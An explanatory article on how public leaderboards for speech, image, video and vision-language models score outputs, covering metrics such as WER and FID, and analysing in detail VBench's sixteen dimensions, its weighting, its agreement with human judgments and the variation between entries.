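# Public leaderboards for image, video, speech and vision-language models: how they are built and what they can compare

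## What a leaderboard measures, and why generated output is hard to score

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on fixed tests, or by the votes of people who compare their outputs. Developers cite leaderboards as evidence of progress, and engineers use them to decide which model to build on. The best known rank chatbots. Others rank models that work with pictures and sound: generators that turn a written prompt into an image or a video, text-to-speech (TTS) systems, automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems that transcribe speech, and vision-language models (VLMs) that take images and text and answer in text. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 1,045 leaderboards for models with at least a billion parameters.

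### The parts of a leaderboard

Every leaderboard starts from test items, such as recordings to transcribe, pictures with questions attached, or prompts for a generator. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers, and one leaderboard often draws on several benchmarks. The operators also have to fix how each model produces its outputs, because a video generator given a bare prompt faces a different test from one given a prompt that a language model has first expanded into a paragraph. A metric then turns the outputs into numbers, and a further rule combines those numbers into a single score that ranks the models.

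Leaderboards also differ in who may submit and what they submit. On 62% of the boards that Zhao and colleagues found, someone copies in existing scores, or developers test their own models and send in the results. This takes little effort from the operators, and the scores are as trustworthy as whoever sent them. Most of these boards were on one site, Papers With Code, where any registered user could add or change a score, so the 62% reflects that site's design more than general practice. On 9% of boards, developers run the test and send the raw outputs for scoring. On 41%, the operators or independent judges run the models themselves. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some boards use more than one of these methods.

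The Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks speech recognizers, has a fairly strict version of the rule. Contributors send their scores and the scripts that run the model on each test set, and the maintainers check the scripts on their own machines before updating the table (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*).

### A transcript: nearly one right answer

A metric is harder to design when a task has more right answers. Speech recognition comes closest to having only one. Suppose a caller says, "The nurse moved my appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon." The benchmark counts those ten words as the correct transcript, called the reference.

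The usual metric is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recognizer's output with the reference using the fewest possible edits, usually after text normalization, which rewrites both texts to one convention for things like capitals and punctuation. It counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

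Suppose one recognizer writes, "The nurse moved appointment from Tuesday to Thursday after noon." It has deleted "my", substituted "after" for "afternoon", and inserted "noon". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%. Another recognizer writes, "The nurse moved my appointment from Tuesday to Tuesday afternoon." Its only error is substituting "Tuesday" for "Thursday", so its WER is 10%. The second transcript has a third of the first's error rate, but a patient who relied on it would turn up on the wrong day. WER gives every error the same weight, a limitation that *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also describes.

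WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) recorded error rates as high as 2,161% when it did. For a whole test set, the standard calculation in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) divides total errors by total reference words, so a long recording weighs more than a short one.

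Systems with similar error rates can fail in different ways. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a recognizer transcribing eleven sentences of about equal length can reach a 9% word error rate either by getting occasional words wrong throughout or by dropping one sentence and transcribing the other ten perfectly. They tested eleven live dictation systems in October and November 2026. When a speaker read messages in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. When the same speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference was words that Zoom's system left out. The direction of that gap is clear, but its size is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 52 points) because the test used only one speaker and 16 whispered messages.

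A recording can also sometimes have more than one reasonable transcript. For each message, Mansoor and colleagues kept both the script the speaker meant to read and a record of the words actually spoken, and the two differed in 4.2% of words. When de Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe clean recordings, their average word error rate was about 5%, while the best recognizers in the same test got below 2%.

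### A question about a picture: an answer key

In a multiple-choice test, a model might be shown a picture of a market stall with five umbrellas, three of them red, and asked how many are red: (A) two, (B) three, (C) four or (D) five. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one, B. The model's score is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Random guessing among four options averages 25%, so a score of 40% is only 15 percentage points better than chance.

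This is the easiest of the scoring problems, and trouble arises mostly in unusual cases. The model may reply "I can see three red ones" without giving a letter, and then another rule or another language model has to decide that this means B. The answer key may also be wrong, for example because its writer missed an umbrella behind the stall. *Position* (Oh, 2026) cites the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a test for text models, where correcting errors changed the ranking.

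### Several tests, one rank

Scoring against a transcript or an answer key gives one percentage per test set, and most leaderboards use several sets. They commonly combine the scores with a macroaverage, the plain mean in which each set counts equally whatever its size. On the English table of the Open ASR Leaderboard, 3 hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

Here are invented word error rates for two recognizers, where lower is better.

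| | Audiobooks | Podcasts | Meetings | Macroaverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer A | 4% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Recognizer B | 5% | 6% | 10% | 7% |

B ranks first, although A did better on two of the three tests, because B's five-point lead on the meetings test outweighs A's one-point leads on the other two. Without the meetings test, A would lead, 4.5% to 5.5%.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) lists other rules that a board could use. Ranking the models on each test and averaging the ranks would put A first, with 1.33 against 1.67. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, would give a tie, because 4 × 5 × 15 and 5 × 6 × 10 are both 300. The same six scores can therefore produce three different results, depending on the rule for combining them, which few readers of the table will look up.

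Oh examined ten public leaderboards and found that, as in the invented case, one or a few unusual datasets often accounted for the leader's advantage in the average score. The rule for combining scores also affects how easily a developer could rig the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many test sets a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. On a suite of 24 text tasks, the median model would need 13 under the plain mean and 22 if the board ranked models by the average share of rivals they beat on each task.

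### A video from a prompt: no right answer

Given the prompt "a wet dog shakes itself on a beach at sunset", one generator might return a spaniel in close-up and another a distant labrador against the waves. The clips have no frame in common, but they may both be good. A reference video would be little help in scoring them, because a few examples cannot cover the range of acceptable outputs. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty for open-ended generation in general. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also observes that some viewers mind flicker most, while others care more about getting what the prompt asked for.

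Evaluators can score generated output in four ways. They can measure the distance between a whole set of outputs and a set of real images or videos, run specialist detectors that each check one thing, use a judge model (a model that scores another model's output), or ask people to vote.

### Distances between sets: FID and FVD

The standard distance for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The evaluator passes a collection of real images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records the output of a late layer, 2,048 numbers per image. From these features the evaluator works out the mean and the covariance, which describes how the features vary and vary together. The same goes for the generated images, of which Heusel and colleagues used 50,000. FID treats each collection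 as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space and measures how far apart the clouds are:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, r stands for real and g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become more different. A lower score is better, and zero means that the means and covariances match.

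With a single feature, such as brightness, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real photographs have a mean brightness of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose pictures all have a brightness of exactly 5 scores 0 + 4 = 4. A generator whose pictures vary as much as the real ones, but are each two units too bright, has a quite different fault and gets the same score, 4 + 0 = 4.

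The Fréchet video distance (FVD) uses the same formula with different features. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, took the features from I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions in YouTube clips, so that they would reflect movement as well as appearance. They also found that two samples from the same collection of videos have an FVD above zero because the samples are finite. FVD values are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes.

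These distances track image quality in some tests but not in others. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs with noise, blur and black rectangles, FID rose with the damage. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reported no correlation between FID and how often people mistook generated images for real ones, but did find one when it used features from a newer network, DINOv2. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, with between 15 and 50 refinement steps per image. More steps generally improved the images' scores on ImageReward, a model that only estimates human taste. FID also improved when the real images used for comparison were faces, but it got worse when they came from COCO, a collection of varied everyday scenes. Switching to DINOv2 did not remove this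 dependence on the choice of real images.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, offer an explanation for the COCO result. About two thirds of the rise in FID lay along one direction in feature space, which they interpret as simplicity of composition. With more steps, the generator produced more tidy pictures of a single subject and fewer cluttered scenes like those in COCO.

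FVD can fail to penalize unstable motion. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, warped real videos in two ways. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same distortion, so the movement stayed steady. In the other, the distortion was slightly milder but changed from frame to frame, which people notice at once. The steady set scored 317.10 and the visibly unstable set scored 310.52, where lower is better. Using features from a video network trained without labels made the metric much more sensitive to this instability.

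Even if these distances had none of these faults, a user could learn little from them about any one prompt or skill. FID and FVD are computed only over whole sets, so no single image or clip has a score. Neither formula includes the prompts, so pairing every output with the wrong prompt would not change either distance. Each distance also combines all subjects into one number, so a user cannot see from it that a generator draws landscapes well but hands badly.

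### Detectors, judge models and votes

A specialist detector measures something narrower. An object detector can check whether both the dog and the beach are in the frame, and a motion estimator can check whether anything moves. Huang and colleagues' leaderboard, VBench, uses tools of this kind to score sixteen aspects of a video. The scores are easy to interpret, but an aspect without a good detector is measured badly or not at all, and each detector makes its own mistakes.

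Judge models are more flexible, since a plain question can set them a new task. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), a vision-language model sees a generated image and its prompt and answers yes/no questions one at a time, so that the questions do not interfere with each other. The paper compares three open judge models with people, using a measure on which coin-flipping gets 50%. The best model averaged 70.6%, ranging from 63.1% to 81.3% over four kinds of question. Stronger models now exist, so these figures are not a ceiling, but they are a reason to test a judge before trusting it. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) also describes judge models as approximating human assessments but still showing biases.

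One way to check a judge model is to give it material that should score well. *T2AV-Compass* (2025) tested its judge on 100 real videos. Most visual scores were above 90, but sound effects scored only 83.50, apparently because the judge was too critical of faint background noise in authentic recordings. Sound is a weak point in other judges too. *Omni-Judge* (2026) reports that judge models agree with people better than older metrics do, but that nearly all judge models built for video ignore the soundtrack.

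That leaves asking people directly. A voter sees two outputs for the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks one. The board then converts the wins into a rating for each model, usually a Bradley-Terry rating. Lan and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but add that it is expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. It also gets harder as a board grows, because the number of possible pairs rises from 190 with 20 models to 780 with 40. A vote alone doesn't record why someone preferred an output.

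### Where the main boards fall

The Open ASR Leaderboard scores models against reference transcripts, and the Open VLM Leaderboard, which averages tests of picture understanding, mostly uses answer keys. VBench and its successor VBench-2.0 score generated videos, which have no right answer. Automatic tests for text-to-image models also score outputs with no right answer, although many break the prompt into small questions that do have one. For synthetic speech, a speech recognizer can transcribe the audio so that word errors can be counted against the text the system had to read, but no comparable test exists for whether the voice sounds natural. The arenas rank image and video models by people's blind choices between two outputs, so they don't need a right answer.

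## VBench: sixteen scores for a generated video

VBench is a benchmark and public leaderboard for models that generate short videos from written prompts. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presented it at a computer vision conference in 2024. They objected to measures like FVD, which summarize a model's performance in one number.

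VBench splits quality into sixteen dimensions and scores each separately. Seven can be judged without seeing the prompt: subject stability, background stability, flicker, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, beauty, and technical faults such as blur. The other nine measure how well the video matches the prompt: single objects, several objects at once, human actions, colors, positions, scenes, visual style, camera effects, and the overall match.

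### The prompts

Each dimension has prompts that give a model a chance to fail on it. For subject consistency, Huang and colleagues chose 19 kinds of animals and vehicles and gave each an action, because a subject that stays still is less likely to change shape. For human action, they picked 100 dissimilar activities from Kinetics-400, a collection of labeled action clips. Most prompts are short and plain, such as "a dog and a horse" or "a clock on the left of a vase, front view".

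The weaknesses of the scoring tools also shaped the prompts. VBench leaves out "mouse", which could mean the animal or the device. Its color prompts exclude skateboards and surfboards, because a detector might confuse the two, and the color gold, because it is close to yellow. These choices make the scores more dependable but the test less like ordinary use. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that real requests usually make several demands at once, and that a model can pass narrow tests and still be unpredictable on complex prompts.

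Each dimension has between 72 and 100 prompts, according to *VBench 1.0*, AISBench's manual for a testing toolkit that includes the benchmark. Some dimensions share a set of prompts (subject consistency, smoothness and amount of motion all use the same 72), so the sixteen dimensions need only eleven sets, with 946 prompts in all. The generator makes five videos per prompt, except for the 75 flicker prompts, which get 25 each because a later step discards clips that contain motion. That adds up to 6,230 videos for one model. LaVie, one of the first models tested, needed 90 seconds per video. At that speed, generating the videos one after another takes about six and a half days.

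### Measuring stability

To score subject consistency, VBench passes every frame through DINO, an image network whose output differs noticeably even between two animals of the same species. The output is a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such lists, their cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists are identical. For a video of T frames, where $d_t$ stands for the features of frame t, the score is

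$$S_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\left(d_1\cdot d_t + d_{t-1}\cdot d_t\right)$$

The formula compares each frame with the first frame, to detect slow drift, and with the previous frame, to detect sudden jumps. Suppose a clip has three frames. Frame 2 has a similarity of 0.96 to frame 1, and frame 3 has a similarity of 0.90 to frame 1 and 0.94 to frame 2. Frame 2 scores 0.96, because the first frame is also its previous frame. Frame 3 scores 0.92, the average of its two similarities, and the clip scores 0.94, the average of the two frame scores. In Huang and colleagues' examples, a cow that keeps its appearance scores 96.81% and a cow that visibly changes scores 83.25%.

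The features used to score subject consistency describe the whole frame, not just the subject. A moving camera, or a cow that turns its head, can lower the score even when nothing is wrong with the video. Small faults may have no effect because, as Inbasekar and colleagues point out, VBench shrinks frames to 224 by 224 pixels before extracting features, which averages away subtle drift. Background consistency uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and has much the same limits.

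The flicker score is based on the difference between each pixel's value in one frame and the next, on a scale from 0 to 255, averaged over the whole video. The published score is 255 minus that average, divided by 255. Since movement also changes pixels, the flicker prompts ask for a motionless scene, and a filter removes any video that contains movement. The score therefore misses flicker that appears only around moving things. Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking people to compare four models for flicker on videos with no movement, slight movement and a lot of movement. The three sets of results had correlations of about 99%, so excluding moving videos made little difference for those models.

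To score smoothness, VBench deletes every second frame and has a frame-interpolation model reconstruct them. Interpolation models are built on the assumption that over a fraction of a second things move along a straight line or a simple curve, so the reconstructed frames resemble the deleted ones more closely when the motion is smooth than when it is jerky. Huang and colleagues describe this as a check that motion is smooth and obeys physical laws, but it can only be a weak check on physics, because a video of a glass gliding steadily through a tabletop would score well.

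### Still pictures and the dynamic degree

If a generator repeats a single frame for a prompt that describes movement, every cosine similarity is 1, so both consistency scores are 100%. The flicker score is also 100% because no pixel changes. Interpolating between two identical frames gives nearly the same frame, so the smoothness score is at or near its maximum. This was a practical problem in 2023, when some models tended to produce static videos even for such prompts.

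The dynamic degree dimension is meant to counter this. VBench runs RAFT, a program that estimates optical flow (how far each part of the picture moves between frames), and averages the largest 5% of the movements so that even a small moving object counts. It then uses a threshold to classify each video as moving or still, and the score is the share of videos that move. IPOW, an open-source generator that led the table in July 2026, scored 95.56%, or 344 of 360 videos.

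Dynamic degree measures only whether the motion in a clip exceeds a threshold, so a clip just over it counts as much as a car chase. A panning camera also counts as motion, and presumably so would a distortion such as a melting face. The score depends heavily on subject matter. In a separate test by content category, LaVie's dynamic degree was 39.0% for prompts about people and 5.2% for prompts about architecture.

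The four models in the original study ranked in exactly opposite orders on motion and consistency. VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (89.72%) and the lowest subject consistency (86.24%), while CogVideo had the lowest dynamic degree (42.22%) and the highest subject consistency (92.19%). Huang and colleagues remark that relatively static scenes can "cheat" to get high consistency scores. Newer models largely avoid this trade-off, and IPOW scores above 95% on both measures.

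### Judging the frames

Two learned predictors score the individual frames. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates each frame's beauty from 0 to 10, and a version of MUSIQ trained on ratings of smartphone photographs rates technical faults such as blur, noise and overexposure. VBench averages each score over the video's frames, so the order of the frames doesn't affect either result.

High scores for aesthetic and imaging quality don't mean that a video is realistic. The predictors give higher scores to frames that look like attractive, clean photographs, and much real footage doesn't look like that. Huang and colleagues ran several of the measures on real clips from WebVid-10M, a dataset that developers commonly use to train video generators. The real clips averaged 42.37% for aesthetic quality and 58.22% for imaging quality, while IPOW's generated videos scored 67.42% and 68.86%.

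### Checking the video against the prompt

VBench uses GRiT, an object detector that also writes short captions, to score four of the nine prompt dimensions. For object class, the score is the share of frames in which GRiT finds the requested object. For multiple objects, all of them must be present in the same frame. For spatial relationship, VBench compares the positions of the two detected objects and reduces the score if they overlap too much. For color, it checks the caption for the requested color, but only in frames where GRiT found the object and the caption mentions a color. This keeps the color score separate from the object score, so a model could score well on pink chairs even if it rarely draws a chair.

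A detector will usually register a horse even if it is badly drawn. The scene dimension uses another captioning model, Tag2Text, whose caption must contain the words for the requested scene. A correct video fails if the caption uses a synonym instead.

VBench scores human action by running an action classifier on 16 frames of each video. The video passes if the requested activity is among the classifier's top five labels with high enough confidence. Movement seems to matter less to this score than the name implies. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on frames from three still-image generators, which scored between 89.0% and 91.8%, within the four video models' range of 78.2% to 96.8%. Presumably the classifier can often identify guitar playing, for example, from a pose and a guitar.

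The remaining three dimensions measure the similarity between the video's features and the text's features. CLIP is used for visual styles such as "Van Gogh style". ViCLIP, a related network for video, is used for camera effects such as "zoom in" and for the overall match with the prompt. These similarity scores are low even for good videos. A clip of the Shanghai waterfront that looks like a Van Gogh scores 33.07%, while one that doesn't scores 20.93%. A single similarity score also doesn't show which part of the prompt the generator got wrong.

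### From sixteen scores to one

These raw scores are on incompatible scales, since 27% is respectable for overall consistency and would be terrible for subject consistency. Before averaging, VBench rescales each raw score x between two fixed limits:

$$x' = \frac{x - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

Huang and colleagues estimated the limits with extreme cases. For the consistency minimums, they strung together random frames from different real videos, repeated this 1,000 times and kept the lowest score. For flicker and smoothness, they used random noise. They set the maximum at 100% where they judged a video could reach it, and otherwise at the best score they found among real clips. A generated video can exceed these estimates. The Van Gogh clip scored 33.07% for appearance style, above the supposed maximum of 28.55%.

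The quality score is a weighted average of the first seven dimensions, with dynamic degree at weight 0.5 and the others at 1. The semantic score is the plain average of the nine prompt dimensions. The total then counts quality four times as heavily:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{4 \times \text{Quality} + \text{Semantic}}{5}$$

The table shows this calculation for IPOW, using the raw scores that VBench listed in July 2026. The IPOW team generated the videos and the VBench team scored them.

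| Dimension | Limits (%) | IPOW, raw (%) | IPOW, rescaled (%) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 14.62–100 | 97.31 | 96.8 | 12.3 |
| Background consistency | 26.15–100 | 97.67 | 96.8 | 12.3 |
| Temporal flickering | 62.93–100 | 99.76 | 99.4 | 12.3 |
| Motion smoothness | 70.60–99.75 | 97.94 | 93.8 | 12.3 |
| Dynamic degree | 0–100 | 95.56 | 95.6 | 6.2 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0–100 | 67.42 | 67.4 | 12.3 |
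| Imaging quality | 0–100 | 68.86 | 68.9 | 12.3 |
| Object class | 0–100 | 97.43 | 97.4 | 2.2 |
| Multiple objects | 0–100 | 95.96 | 96.0 | 2.2 |
| Human action | 0–100 | 97.00 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Color | 0–100 | 97.15 | 97.2 | 2.2 |
| Spatial relationship | 0–100 | 97.80 | 97.8 | 2.2 |
| Scene | 0–82.22 | 76.32 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| Appearance style | 0.09–28.55 | 23.60 | 82.6 | 2.2 |
| Temporal style | 0–36.40 | 27.59 | 75.8 | 2.2 |
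| Overall consistency | 0–36.40 | 26.77 | 73.5 | 2.2 |

For quality, the six full-weight scores plus half the dynamic degree score add up to 570.9, and dividing by the total weight of 6.5 gives 87.83. The nine semantic scores average 90.01. The total is (4 × 87.83 + 90.01) / 5 = 88.266, and the leaderboard shows 88.26.

The leaderboard doesn't show the figures in the last column. The four dimensions on which a still picture does best make up 49% of the total, and dynamic degree makes up 6%. If IPOW's developers had submitted still pictures that were just as attractive and faithful to the prompts, the four stability scores would have risen to their limits and added 1.6 points, while the loss of all dynamic degree would have subtracted 5.9. If the temporal style score had also fallen to zero, the total would have been about 82.3, roughly the same as the score of Gen-3, a commercial video generator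 from 2024 (82.32). So dynamic degree penalizes stills, but not by enough to keep them off the leaderboard.

The limits used for rescaling also affect how much each score counts toward the total. Smoothness has a narrow range, from 70.60% to 99.75%, so rescaling stretches it. One raw percentage point of smoothness moves the total by 0.42 points, compared with 0.02 for object class.

### Comparison with human judgments

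Huang and colleagues checked each dimension against people's preferences, using four models from 2022 and 2023: LaVie, ModelScope, VideoCrafter and CogVideo. Each model made five videos per prompt, which gave five sets of four videos, and annotators compared all six pairs in each set. Subject consistency alone, with 72 prompts, took 72 × 5 × 6 = 2,160 comparisons. Annotators were told to judge only the dimension at hand, even if the other video was better in other ways, and they could declare a tie. If spot checks found errors in more than 10% of a batch, a different annotator relabeled it.

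A model's win ratio is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with ties counting as half a win. The VBench paper calculates one win ratio from people's choices and another from VBench's scores on the same videos, then correlates the two across the four models. The third column below, derived from the published win ratios, shows whether both methods rank the models in the same order.

| Dimension | Correlation | Same order? |
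|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | 0.9980 | Yes |
| Appearance style | 0.9965 | Yes |
| Multiple objects | 0.9898 | Yes |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.9865 | Yes |
| Spatial relationship | 0.9759 | Yes |
| Temporal style | 0.9753 | No |
| Subject consistency | 0.9651 | No |
| Background consistency | 0.9412 | No |
| Scene | 0.9407 | No |
| Overall consistency | 0.9327 | Yes |
| Imaging quality | 0.9216 | Yes |
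| Human action | 0.8915 | No |
| Temporal flickering | 0.8873 | Yes |
| Dynamic degree | 0.8209 | Yes |
| Object class | 0.8037 | No |
| Color | 0.6073 | No |

These must be Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line, although the paper calls them Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders. With four untied models, a Spearman correlation can only take values 0.2 apart. The difference matters for subject consistency, where the Pearson correlation is 0.97 but the rank correlation is 0.8, because people preferred ModelScope to CogVideo and VBench scored CogVideo higher.

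Each win ratio is based on a large number of comparisons, so the results for these four models are reliable. But a correlation across models has only four data points, no matter how many videos were compared for each model. A Pearson correlation over four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and nine of the sixteen correlations fall short of that.

A single very weak model can also produce a high correlation. On temporal style, CogVideo came last by both methods, winning 0.13% of comparisons by VBench's scores and 34.87% by people's choices. That was enough for a correlation of 0.98, although the two methods disagreed about which model was best. On color, the correlation was low, but all four models had win ratios close to 50%. Because there was little difference to detect, the low correlation is weak evidence against the color measure.

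The study can't establish whether VBench can separate good models from slightly better ones, which is what a buyer in 2026 wants to know. The four old models had smoothness scores between 91.79% and 96.47%. The ten highest entries in July 2026 lie between 96.92% and 99.16%, about half the spread. Huang and colleagues later added 32 models to the leaderboard, but the text-to-video human study in VBench++, their extended version of the benchmark, still covers four models. Because annotators judged one dimension at a time, the study also provides no evidence for the 4:1 weighting or for the total as a measure of what people prefer.

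Some newer evidence on the total comes from WorldJen, for which Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 blind votes from seven people, one of them a co-author, on videos from six models that were current in March 2026. Two of the six, Wan 2.2 A14B and the much smaller Wan 2.1 1.3B, also appear on VBench's board with videos that the VBench team generated itself. The WorldJen ratings imply that people would choose the larger model's video about 72% of the time. VBench gives the smaller model 83.31 and the larger one 82.61 with plain prompts or 84.23 with prompts that a language model had optimized. The two tests used different prompts, so this is a loose comparison of a single pair, but voters saw a clear gap between two models whose VBench totals are close.

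Inbasekar and colleagues also estimated how well sixteen dimensions of their own, scored by a judge model, predicted the votes. Following the prompt received 39% of the weight, about twice its share in VBench's total. The estimate is rough, since the fitted weights predicted only 62.6% of held-out votes, against 50% for guessing, and the authors advise against interpreting individual weights. I would still trust it more than an untested ratio for predicting which video people will pick.

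VBench's total score largely leaves out physical plausibility. *WorldModelBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether generated videos obey physical laws, compared its own win rates with VBench's. The two correlated fairly well on the quality of individual frames (0.69), but the correlation between VBench's total and adherence to physics was only 0.28. Of the six individual dimensions compared, which included smoothness, aesthetic quality had the highest correlation with adherence to physics, at 0.41, and dynamic degree had the lowest, at −0.05.

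### VBench++

VBench++ extends the benchmark to models that animate a given picture. Huang and colleagues assembled a set of mostly 4K photographs and a method for cropping them to different shapes, so that each model can work in its usual format. Three new dimensions measure whether the video keeps the subject of the picture, keeps its background, and follows one of seven camera instructions, such as "pan left". The best model tested followed the camera instruction 35.44% of the time. Four more dimensions cover trustworthiness: fairness across cultures, gender bias, skin tone bias and safety. To measure gender bias, a program classifies the faces by gender in ten videos of a nurse, for example, and the score falls as the split becomes less even. A 7:3 split scores 0.6. Huang and colleagues also released VBench-Long for longer videos.

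The image-to-video table uses its own formula, which gives equal weight to video quality and agreement with the input picture. The still-picture problem is clearest here. Animate-Anything had the highest subject consistency of the seven models in the paper, 98.90%, but a dynamic degree of 2.68%.

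## What moves a model up the VBench table

The VBench table of July 2026 has 72 entries, and several models appear more than once. Entries for the same model differ in who generated the videos, what prompts the generator received, or how much the videos move. They are the best evidence in the table of how much the total score can change when the model stays the same.

### Gold, Silver and Bronze

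VBench labels its entries according to who generated the videos. Gold means that the VBench team did. The board defines Silver as videos from a partner team and Bronze as videos from the model's developers, both scored by the VBench team. But the table has no Bronze entries, and all 17 Silver entries use videos from the model's own developers, so the "Sampled by" column is a better guide than the medals to who generated the videos. By default, the table hides results that developers scored themselves.

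Entries that use the developers' own videos take 12 of the top 14 places, but only 5 of the other 58. They include all seven entries above Veo 3, a Google model that scores 85.06 with videos from the VBench team. Selection explains part of this difference, because the VBench team has tested many old or weak models, while developers have little reason to submit a model that would do badly. Comparing entries for the same model avoids this selection effect.

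| Entry | Videos from | Dynamic degree (%) | Scene (%) | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, rewritten prompts | VBench team | 61.02 | 56.80 | 85.42 | 79.50 | 84.23 |
| Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, original prompts | VBench team | 68.24 | 34.38 | 85.03 | 72.92 | 82.61 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, March 2025 | Developers | 85.56 | 52.73 | 85.30 | 80.09 | 84.26 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, May 2025 | VBench team | 65.19 | 41.96 | 85.23 | 75.65 | 83.31 |
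| Open-Sora-2.0, March 31, 2025 | Developers | 71.39 | 52.71 | 85.40 | 80.12 | 84.34 |
| Open-Sora-2.0, March 14, 2025 | Developers | 20.74 | 52.71 | 82.10 | 80.14 | 81.71 |
| HunyuanVideo, May 2025 | VBench team | 71.94 | 54.46 | 85.07 | 76.88 | 83.43 |
| HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | VBench team | 70.83 | 53.88 | 85.09 | 75.82 | 83.24 |

The VBench team generated both sets of HunyuanVideo videos, five months apart, and the totals differ by 0.19, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A change of software can make a larger difference, as with CogVideoX-2B, which scores 80.91 in one implementation and 81.55 in another, again with videos from the VBench team. A gap of half a point between two rows is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

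Researchers still use VBench to detect much smaller differences. *NOVA* (2026), which presents a way to speed up video generators, reports totals at most 0.05 points below those of the original models. Unlike the leaderboard, that comparison holds the model, prompts and settings fixed.

### Rewriting the prompts

A language model can expand VBench's short prompts into detailed descriptions before the video generator sees them. In February 2026 the VBench team tested Wan2.2-T2V-A14B with and without this step, using Qwen to rewrite the prompts. Rewriting raised the total score by 1.62 points, enough to separate 15th place from 27th.

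The semantic score accounts for 1.32 of those points. The scene score rose from 34.38% to 56.80%, which added 0.61 points to the total. Human action rose from 83.40% to 96.40% and object class from 85.04% to 94.06%. The frames' aesthetic scores also rose, but fewer videos contained motion, and these two effects nearly canceled out. Scores for color and spatial relationship fell slightly.

One likely reason for the gain is that recent generators learn from captions much longer than VBench's prompts. The *Open-Sora 2.0* technical report (2025) describes training captions that cover the subject, its actions, the background, the lighting, the camera movement and the style. A generator trained this way may handle a short prompt poorly. Longer prompts presumably also help on the scene test, where a captioning model must name the requested place, because they make the generator show the place more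 clearly.

LTX-2 shows how much lower a model can score when its prompts aren't rewritten. It entered the table in February 2026 with the original prompts and scored 79.35, below AnimateDiff-V2 from 2024 (80.27) and its predecessor, LTX-Video (80.00). Its quality score is higher than either model's, but its semantic score is only 60.34, with 15.90% for scene and 58.02% for object class.

Inbasekar and colleagues collected blind votes that imply viewers would choose a video from LTX-2 over one from Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B about 67% of the time. VBench, using videos its own team generated, scores the Wan model about four points higher. Inbasekar and colleagues had a language model expand their prompts, so voters saw what LTX-2 does with detailed instructions. They also ran LTX-2 through a commercial service, so the prompts may not be the only difference between the two tests.

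Huang and colleagues require the standard prompt list by default to keep comparisons fair. But their software identifies each video by a file name containing the original prompt, so it cannot detect when the generator received a longer one. Only six of the 72 names in the table indicate whether the prompts were rewritten. The maintainers describe the models' settings on a separate page.

Rewriting prompts with a language model is legitimate, and if a service does it automatically, the score with rewriting is closer to what its users will get. But that score measures the generator and the language model together, so it can't be fairly compared with the score of a generator that used the original prompts.

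### Who generates the videos

Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B scores 84.26 with its developers' videos and 83.31 with the VBench team's. Differences in motion explain little of this gap. More of the developers' videos pass the dynamic degree test (85.56% versus 65.19%), which adds 1.25 points to their total, but their lower scores for smoothness, appearance and stability subtract 1.19.

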